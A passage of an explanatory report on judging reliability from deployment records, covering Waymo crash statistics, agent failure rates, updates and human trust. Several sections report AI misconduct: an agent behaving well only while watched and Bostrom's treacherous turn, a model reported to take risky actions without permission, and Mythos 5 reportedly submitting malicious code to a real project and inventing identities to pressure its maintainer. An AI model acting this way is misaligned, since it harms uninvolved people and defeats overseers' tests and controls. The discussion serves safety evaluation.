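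The hub lists the exact reduction in serious crashes as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. The expected number at the human rate is therefore 55/0.9482 = 58, and Waymo had 3. If serious crashes are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An underlying average of 0.62 would produce three or more crashes 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 58 gives a rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

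There were 183 crashes with any injury, against 1,024 expected, and the same steps give a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human benchmark.

Three crashes can support such a strong conclusion only because human drivers would have had so many more. An earlier version of Waymo's hub, with data through March 2026, reported 47 fewer serious crashes and a 94% reduction, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The estimate then rose to 95% because the cars drove for another three months without a fourth serious crash. It could also fall, because the hub uses police reports to classify crashes as serious and marks a case "unknown" if Waymo cannot obtain the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the figure from 95% to 90%.

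### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The 58 and the 1,024 are estimates of crashes that never happened, so the comparison depends on how Waymo calculates them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type* that the benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and matches Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations, so it covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile.

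Another adjustment accounts for crashes that people never report. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes do not reach the police, so Waymo divides the human injury count by 0.68. Without this step, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the count of serious crashes because no good estimate of unreported ones exists. If people fail to report some of them, the 95% reduction is too low.

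Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Because crashes in police data involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

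San Francisco strongly influences the total. It supplied 30% of the miles but about 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If San Francisco's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. In Los Angeles, where the benchmark is much lower, the hub reports a 65% reduction.

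Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It has a partial answer on old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

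Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which probably explains part of the reduction in injuries. But it cannot explain why crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven far enough for one to reach statistical significance. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock use, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles they calculate are needed to show that a fleet is no worse than that rate. With one death, it would need about 435 million. The national rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to what Waymo's own benchmark would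 be.

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate. If Waymo's true fatality rate is 80% below the national rate for human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower. If its rate is only 20% lower, Waymo would need the 11 billion miles in the RAND calculation, about 40 times what it has driven.

The low number of serious crashes is encouraging evidence about deaths, but not conclusive, because a car could avoid most serious crashes and still handle a few deadly situations badly. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on the quality of Waymo's own simulations.

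### An independent study and the critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies have to report much smaller collisions than people do, so a direct comparison would have been biased against the companies' cars. IIHS therefore read the descriptions in the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

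According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Collision Repair Mag, *Autonomous Advancement*), a reduction of 68%. Given a Poisson interval around the 64 crashes, the reduction could range from about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

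The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. On its hub, Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes and uses a benchmark weighted towards the streets where the cars drive. Readers therefore need to know the type of crash and the benchmark to interpret a result for one city.

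Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This fits the hub's data, in which front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of the 183 injury crashes. A cautious driver has more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The researchers also warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

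Critics have long objected that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with that of human drivers. NBC Bay Area reported this objection in December 2024, when Waymo's cars had driven just over 25 million miles. Waymo replies that the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller of the two samples and on the size of the difference. In its example, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles would be significantly below the human rate even if the human data covered only 10 million miles. Waymo is right about injuries and serious crashes, where the expected numbers are now large, but the objection still holds for deaths.

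Phil Koopman, who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, questions the assumption behind all such calculations that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agrees that this is normally false. He still defends the calculation as a best case, because if a claim fails even when every mile is counted as relevant, excluding some miles can only weaken it. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it.

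NBC Bay Area also described other complaints that a crash count leaves out, including accusations that Waymo's cars had blocked first responders and nearly hit school crossing guards. Waymo's data include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not the delay to a fire engine stuck behind one. Remote staff can give the cars information in unusual situations, so even the driverless record is of a system with some human help.

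### Why software agents are harder to measure

Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a serious crash is hard to miss. With software agents, it is often unclear how much work they have done, and serious failures can easily go unnoticed. Their failures are also less likely than car crashes to be independent of one another.

A refund agent's cases share a policy document, a database and a model, so one fault can cause errors in a whole batch. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for such grouping by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If 3,000 error-free refunds came from 60 days of 50 refunds each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9 and the record is equivalent to about 508 independent cases. That supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%, whereas 3,000 independent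 cases would support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

When failures are bunched, a record that contains errors also gives a less precise estimate of the error rate. The first retailer's agent made 34 wrong proposals in 2,000. If the errors were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 1.1% and 2.3%. Pan and colleagues recommend widening such intervals when counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If the variance is four times the Poisson value, the interval doubles in width and runs from about 0.6% to 2.8%.

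Using one agent to check another helps less when their errors are correlated. If two agents each err on 1% of refunds and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one refund in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker misses half of the first agent's errors, the combined rate is 1 in 200. Using a different model for the checker may not make the errors independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe how programs written by separate teams still failed on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

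The same record can look better or worse depending on the unit of exposure. Suppose the agent makes 15 tool calls for each refund. A clean record of 2,000 refunds gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.15% per refund, or 0.01% per tool call. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who mistakes the per-call figure for the per-refund figure will think the agent is 15 times more reliable than the record can show.

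Unnoticed failures have a similar effect. If the retailer notices only a share d of all failures, a clean record limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/n and the rate of all failures to 3/(nd). If half of the failures go unnoticed, the retailer needs about 6,000 apparently clean refunds to support 99.9% reliability. It also needs an estimate of d, which it cannot get from the clean record.

Finally, a low failure rate may not be low enough if one failure can be very expensive. With 2,995 clean refunds, the retailer can rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. If a failure costs £15, the expected loss is then at most 1.5p per refund. But if the agent could also send out a faulty batch of payments worth £50,000, the expected loss from that failure alone could be up to £50 per refund. To show that this loss is at most 10p, the retailer would need to rule out a rate above two in a million, which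 takes about 1.5 million clean refunds. If the payment system caps the loss from any one failure at £500, about 15,000 clean refunds are enough.

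## Does a record still count after an update or on a new task?

Anyone who relies on a deployment record, formally or informally, assumes that the agent, its tasks and its working conditions will stay much the same. If the refund agent has handled 2,995 refunds without a failure while clerks checked its work, that record supports a claim of 99.9% reliability for the same agent on the same kind of refund. The record no longer supports that claim if the vendor has replaced the model, the retailer wants the agent to handle insurance claims, or the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking.

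Waymo calls its robotaxi crash comparison "retrospective validation". To judge whether its cars are ready, it uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

### When an update changes the agent

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

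On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had found that the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. The company reversed the change on 7 April because users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost access to the reasons for its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

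On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep final responses under about 100 words unless the task needed more. The company removed it four days later because it had made the agent's code worse. At least one of the three changes was active for 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April.

Internal testing failed to prevent each problem for a different reason. Tests showed a slight loss of quality at medium effort, but Anthropic judged that the gain in speed was worth it. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the company's own staff, who used the product every day. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers. Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the length instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

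A drop that small is hard to detect. If a change lowers the share of tasks an agent solves from 70% to 67%, testers who give each version its own random set of tasks would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No single user could have run that many in four days.

Users nevertheless exposed the problems. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March 2026, but at first it could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty the year before, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's responses worse. Anthropic credits the people who sent reports through the feedback command or posted specific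 examples that its engineers could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

The model's name stayed the same during the first two changes. Opus 4.6 behaved differently inside Claude Code, while developers using Anthropic's API saw no change. In early April, two firms could both have reported using Opus 4.6 while using different agents. For this reason, Pan and colleagues tie a claim of reliability to the exact configuration in use. They advise firms to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. If the log also records the version with each outcome, an analyst can compare failure rates before and after a change.

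### How much of an old record to keep

Some of an old record remains useful after an update. The refund log still shows how many orders customers dispute and which tricks they try, because those are facts about the customers. The agent's past failure rate should count for less, because the update may have changed how the agent behaves.

One method, which statisticians call a power prior, is to count each old case as a fraction w of a new one. Leaving aside any earlier belief, the estimated failure rate is then

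(w × old failures + new failures) / (w × old cases + new cases)

The first retailer's agent made 34 wrong proposals in 2,000 refunds. Suppose that after an update it makes 9 in the next 200.

| Weight on each old case (w) | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 0 | 4.5% |

If the retailer counts the old record at full weight, the change is barely visible in the combined error rate. Had the update made no difference, 9 or more errors in 200 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the retailer has good reason to set w close to zero. The old record is still useful as a baseline, because the retailer needs the earlier error rate of 1.7% to see that 4.5% is high.

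Until new results arrive, w has to be set by judging how much the update matters. A new model would normally justify a much lower weight than a new sentence in the instructions, but Claude Code's length limit was only a new sentence, and Anthropic's engineers had felt confident about it. Rebuilding a discounted record also takes time. With w = 0.1, the 2,995 clean refunds count as about 300 and support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The retailer would need about 2,700 more clean refunds to get back to 0.1%.

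Large faults show up much sooner than small ones. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 5%. After 50 refunds without a failure, that chance falls to about 0.9%. If the suspected rise is only to 0.3%, the same 50 refunds lower the chance to about 9%. A short period of close checking after each update therefore protects well against large faults but hardly at all against small ones. Anthropic now plans a period of limited use and a gradual release for any change that might make its agent less intelligent.

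Developers usually expect updates to improve a system, but this can be hard to confirm even with years of data. Pan and colleagues fitted a monthly trend to how often Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The estimated rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over two years, but the monthly counts varied so much that the trend was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

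### Earlier models as evidence about a new one

A newly released model has no deployment record of its own, so its developer may use the records of earlier models. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers whether the model could have dangerous goals and pursue them consistently across many situations. The company argues that such goals would probably have produced warning signs in its earlier models, which people had used widely, including for high-stakes work. It had seen none, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar to its predecessor in training and capability.

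Anthropic acknowledges that the argument won't work for every future model. The earlier model must have been trained similarly to the new one and not be dramatically less capable. The developer must also have been able to see clearly how people used it, and researchers must have searched thoroughly for problems. Even then, someone could have tampered with the new model's training data.

Some models fall outside these limits. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic found that its analysis of Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives less weight to earlier models' records when it assesses Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. This is sensible, but the evidence is then weakest for the models that differ most from those people have already used.

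IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, according to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents with the model involved earlier internal versions, and the final version is greatly improved. That may well be true, but a developer who discounts the failures of earlier versions should also discount their good conduct.

Developers can also base one comparison on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. If the company was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason. When it later released Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity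 tests had made it less certain.

### From one task to another

People often treat an agent's record as evidence about tasks the record does not cover. A manager who has seen the refund agent settle a complicated dispute will probably expect it to calculate a restocking fee correctly, which would be a reasonable guess about a human clerk.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how a right or wrong answer to one question changed their expectations about another, and collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were regular enough for software to predict. The researchers then examined how well language models answered the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those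 questions than less capable ones.

This can happen because people see a more capable model do well on one task and then trust it too much on others. Suppose a strong agent settles disputes well but gets 3% of restocking fees wrong. The manager is impressed by its work on disputes and stops checking the fees, so 30 wrong fees in every 1,000 reach customers. A weaker agent gets 10% of the fees wrong, but it also makes obvious mistakes elsewhere, so clerks check everything. They catch nine errors in ten, and only 10 wrong fees in every 1,000 reach customers.

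GPT-4 is long out of date, but later in 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* that newer models of the time had improved on hard tasks while still failing some easy ones. Users therefore could not pick a difficulty level below which it was safe to stop checking. An agent that made no mistakes on easy tasks would remove this problem.

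More recent models also behave unevenly. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes Opus 4.6 as sometimes too eager, taking risky actions without asking permission. Better instructions reduced some of this behaviour in coding, but not when the model operated programs through their graphical interfaces. Another test, not designed to examine alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its main alignment tests.

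Waymo's record shows how much a change in the mix of tasks can matter. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in the human benchmark. If they made up half on another kind of road, and Waymo's percentage reductions for front-to-rear crashes and for all other crashes stayed the same, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 68%. The benchmark excludes freeways, so applying even this adjustment to them would be a guess.

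A retailer can treat a new task much like a new version, giving cases from the old task only partial weight until it has results from the new one. Recording results by type of case from the start will help it choose that weight.

### When good behaviour depends on being watched

A record can also mislead when the agent and its tasks stay the same but its incentives change. Suppose the vendor trained the refund agent to make proposals that clerks approve. The agent may have learned either to follow the refund policy or to propose whatever the clerks will accept. Both kinds of agent make the same proposals while careful clerks check every refund, but they may behave very differently once the clerks are gone.

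Bayes' rule shows why a longer record of the same sort would not help. If A is the agent that follows the policy and B is the agent that only seeks approval, then

odds of A over B after the record = odds before × P(record if A) / P(record if B)

If both agents would produce the same record, the last fraction is 1 and the record doesn't change the odds, whether it contains 2,000 refunds or 2 million.

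Economists have studied a related problem in people and firms. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson model a chain store that faces possible rivals in one town after another. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 if it opens and the chain tolerates it, loses 0.5 if the chain starts a price war, and gets nothing if it stays away. A price war costs an ordinary chain money, but rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is tough and prefers to fight. An ordinary chain may therefore fight early rivals so that later ones still think it might be tough. With these numbers, rivals stay away as long as at least ten remain, even if the chance that the chain is tough is only 1 in 1,000, because 0.5¹⁰ is slightly less than 0.001.

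While many rivals remain, tough and ordinary chains would both fight, so a price war is no evidence that a chain is tough. Towards the end, an ordinary chain sometimes gives in, so a fight starts to help rivals tell the two apart. Good conduct is similarly weak evidence about an agent when the agent has the most to gain from a good reputation.

Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that an AI with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it or switch it off, and to stop doing so once it was strong enough to resist them. He called this change a treacherous turn. He imagined years in which driverless vehicles and other machines have fewer accidents as they become smarter, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That conclusion would fit the whole record but could still be wrong about a system powerful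 enough to resist correction.

For this argument to hold, the AI must have such goals, understand its situation and avoid giving itself away over an enormous number of uses. If it slipped once in every 100,000 uses on average, the chance of no slip in a million uses would be about 0.005%. A large record therefore makes a careless deceiver unlikely, as long as someone would have noticed a slip.

Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle behave well for many months to avoid being caught, in which case its clean record would not be enough to show it was safe. The company thinks models up to the level of Opus 4.6 are very unlikely to reach that point without earlier failures that reveal the danger. It also reports that when researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, the model readily confessed until they gave it further intensive training. But it accepts that Mythos Preview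 is much more capable than the models in some of its experiments of this kind, which limits how far their results apply.

### Evidence that can separate the two kinds of agent

To tell a reliable agent from one that behaves well only when it has to, people need evidence that would probably differ between the two. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, could provide some, because two models that act alike may still compute their actions differently. Anthropic cites such research as reassurance about its recent models, but says it had done only a limited amount.

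Varied tests can also help if the agent does not recognise them. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent behaves well only under supervision, and it runs ten tests in which the clerks appear to be absent. If such an agent would misbehave in 30% of the tests it does not recognise, and it recognises none of them, ten clean tests lower the retailer's estimate to about 0.3%. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test and behaves well whenever it does, the estimate falls only to about 7.6%.

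AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers such testing much harder than measuring capability, because the tester has to find out what a model will do when it has the opportunity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases of it.

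An incident can reveal behaviour that neither ordinary use nor planned tests had shown. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the conditions differed from those of a public release. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, but the attack failed.

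In a further investigation published in October 2026, AISI researchers replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, then attacked anyway, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions. In its written reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. This behavior looks more like that of an agent trying to finish its task than one hiding a long-term plan.

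Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The lower rates are reassuring if those models are less willing to cause harm, but much less so if they were only better at recognising tests. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

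Random audits of real work avoid part of this difficulty. If the retailer lets the agent pay small refunds without approval and checks a random sample a week later, the agent cannot tell which payments someone will check. An agent that cheats on unsupervised payments will therefore cheat on some of the sampled ones. The method suits a £15 refund, which the retailer can afford to lose. It is of little use for actions that nobody can undo, or against an agent that would wait to cheat until much more than £15 was at stake.

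## How does experience change people's trust?

A clerk who works with the refund agent every day comes to expect more of it when it gets a refund right and less when it gets one wrong, probably without ever calculating an upper limit on its failure rate. Researchers have studied how such expectations change, mostly in short experiments where they control when and how often a system fails. Most experiments from before 2025 used simulated drones, image classifiers or prediction models rather than language models, so it matters whether newer work agrees with them.

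### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, the same tool that statisticians use for failure rates. One parameter, α, adds up the good experiences and the other, β, adds up the bad ones. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

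Each success adds s to α, and each failure adds f to β. If f is larger than s, a failure counts for more than a success.

Suppose a clerk starts with α = 3 and β = 1, so trust is 0.75. Let s = 1 and f = 3. The agent then handles ten refunds and gets one wrong. The table compares a failure on the second refund with one on the ninth.

| Refund | Trust if refund 2 fails | Trust if refund 9 fails |
|---|---|---|
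| Start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The early failure lowers trust by 30 points and the late one by only 18, because by then the clerk has seen more refunds succeed. But both clerks finish at 12/16, or 0.75, because the final values of α and β depend only on how many refunds succeeded and failed.

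In the model, two people who have seen the same cases end with the same trust, whatever the order. The order does affect their trust along the way. Over the ten refunds, trust averages 0.66 with the early failure and 0.85 with the late one. This temporary difference can have a lasting effect if trust determines whether the clerk keeps using the agent. A clerk who gives up when trust falls below 0.55 would stop after the early failure and never see the eight successes that would have followed.

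If the agent succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With these weights, the clerk's trust in an agent that gets 90% of refunds right levels off at 0.75, however long the clerk uses it. An ideal observer's trust would approach 0.9. If trust is meant as an estimate of how often the agent is right, the clerk is too pessimistic. The extra caution may still be sensible if a wrong refund costs more than a right one saves.

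Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an automated detector, right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, warned them of threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes. It did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the detector did.

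### First impressions

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether the timing of errors affects trust. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI classifier. Of the 40 labels, 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

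The order made no significant difference among the novices. They trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell when it was wrong. Experts reported much lower trust on average if they saw the errors first. Based on the F statistic, the interaction between expertise and order accounts for about 20% of the variance in average trust that remains after their separate effects.

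The Beta model predicts higher average trust among people who see the errors last, because they spend half the experiment with no reason to doubt the system. Better evidence that order has a lasting effect comes from the end of the experiment, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experts who had seen the correct labels first then gave significantly higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy than experts who had seen the errors first, which the Beta model cannot explain. Of the 27 experts in the errors-first group, 11 wrote that they had never trusted the system, and only 8 said their trust had grown. However, order had no significant effect on answers to a closing questionnaire about trust (p = 0.055), so the lasting effect is clearer for perceived accuracy than for trust itself.

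In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 participants rate their trust in an automated adviser after each of three sessions in a week. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements and could ask the adviser for a suggestion. The adviser was either always right or always wrong within a session, which gave eight possible orders across the three sessions.

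People who had one accurate session had higher average trust in the adviser over the week if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). The researchers take this as a sign that first impressions matter, but the comparison has the same weakness as the experts' average. If each session counts as one case, the Beta model with the clerk's weights gives an average of 0.55 when the accurate session comes first and 0.36 when it comes last, although both groups finish at 0.36.

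The model fits the groups with two accurate sessions less well. It predicts average trust of 0.73 if the bad session came last and 0.49 if it came first, but the groups did not differ significantly. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But in the group that began with bad advice, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, so people may recover from a bad start faster than the model predicts.

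### Why a failure counts for more than a success

When the clerk's trust is 0.75, the weights in the example make a success raise it by 5 points and a failure lower it by 32. Failures would still have a larger effect if both weights were 1. A success would again raise trust by 5 points, but a failure would lower it by 15, because the clerk expects a success and so learns more from a failure. Therefore, even if trust falls further after errors than it rises after correct answers in an experiment, we can't conclude from that alone that people overreact to errors.

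To show that, researchers have to compare failures and successes that were equally surprising. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) did so with data from 240 people who used a simulated AI assistant. Participants were somewhat less likely to change their stated opinion of the assistant after a correct answer than after an equally surprising error (odds ratio 0.88). The effect is in the same direction as in the drone study, but much smaller than a threefold weight on failures might suggest. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the odds ratio measures whether people changed their opinion, not how much. The paper also notes that people who already rate an assistant highly have little room to raise their rating.

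### Stated and observed accuracy

Many users are told how accurate an AI system is before they use it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, examined how long this information continues to affect trust. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

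The stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's answer and how much trust they reported, though the effect was smaller after they had learned the observed accuracy. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference, although doctors or pilots might react differently when much more is at stake.

The Beta model treats a stated accuracy like cases the user has already seen. Suppose people give it the weight of 20 cases. A claim of 95% counts as 19 successes and 1 failure, and a claim of 60% as 12 successes and 8 failures. If successes and failures have equal weight, trust starts at 0.95 after the higher claim and 0.60 after the lower one. After 20 real cases with 16 successes, trust is 35/40 = 0.875 and 28/40 = 0.70, respectively. The gap has halved from 35 points to 17.5, which fits the first experiment.

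The second experiment fits the Beta calculation less well. The stated accuracy still had a significant effect when the observed accuracy was 100%, but at most a very small one when the observed accuracy was 55%. Under the calculation, the gap would be 17.5 points in both cases. People may have stopped believing the claim once the model performed badly, instead of averaging it with what they saw. A retailer that reads "99.8% accurate" on a vendor's website may likewise give the figure some weight while the agent does fairly well, then dismiss it entirely after a poor month.

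### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Yin and colleagues also describe two earlier findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people trusted a prediction about a song's popularity or a romantic match more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's prediction and their own.

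Both can be true if people expect a lot of algorithms at first but forgive their mistakes less than a person's. Suppose an agent gets 90% of refunds right and a clerk gets 80% right. If a manager weights the agent's failures three times as heavily as its successes, but weights the clerk's failures and successes equally, trust settles at 0.75 for the agent and 0.80 for the clerk. The manager then prefers the clerk, even though the clerk makes twice as many mistakes.

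Learning of an algorithm's errors does not always reduce trust in it. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to trust the model more once they learned that it had done better than they had, even though it had been wrong in a fifth of cases. This did not hold when the model's accuracy was far below the stated figure. Participants saw a score for 20 predictions and got no feedback on individual errors. This may explain part of the difference from the 2015 result, because people who watch a failure happen may remember little else, whereas a score counts every prediction equally.

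Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could make minor adjustments to its predictions. The equivalent for the refund agent would be letting clerks change a proposed payment by a few pounds instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

The 2026 experiments do not show people abandoning AI systems in large numbers after seeing errors. However, none of them included a human adviser as the alternative, so they do not test algorithm aversion directly.

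### How quickly opinions change

In the experiment behind *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*) measured how far people's opinions of a simulated assistant moved after each case. They gave each of 240 participants ten cases in each of three tasks, all with the same assistant. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each case, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

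The researchers compared these opinions with a Bayesian benchmark fitted to the participants. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one error. Suppose someone starts at 70% and says a correct answer would raise this to 73% and an error would lower it to 63%. Those replies match a Beta prior equivalent to nine cases. After a real error, a Bayesian with that prior would move the full 7 points, to 63%. On average, participants moved about half as far as the benchmark, which in this example would leave them at about 66%.

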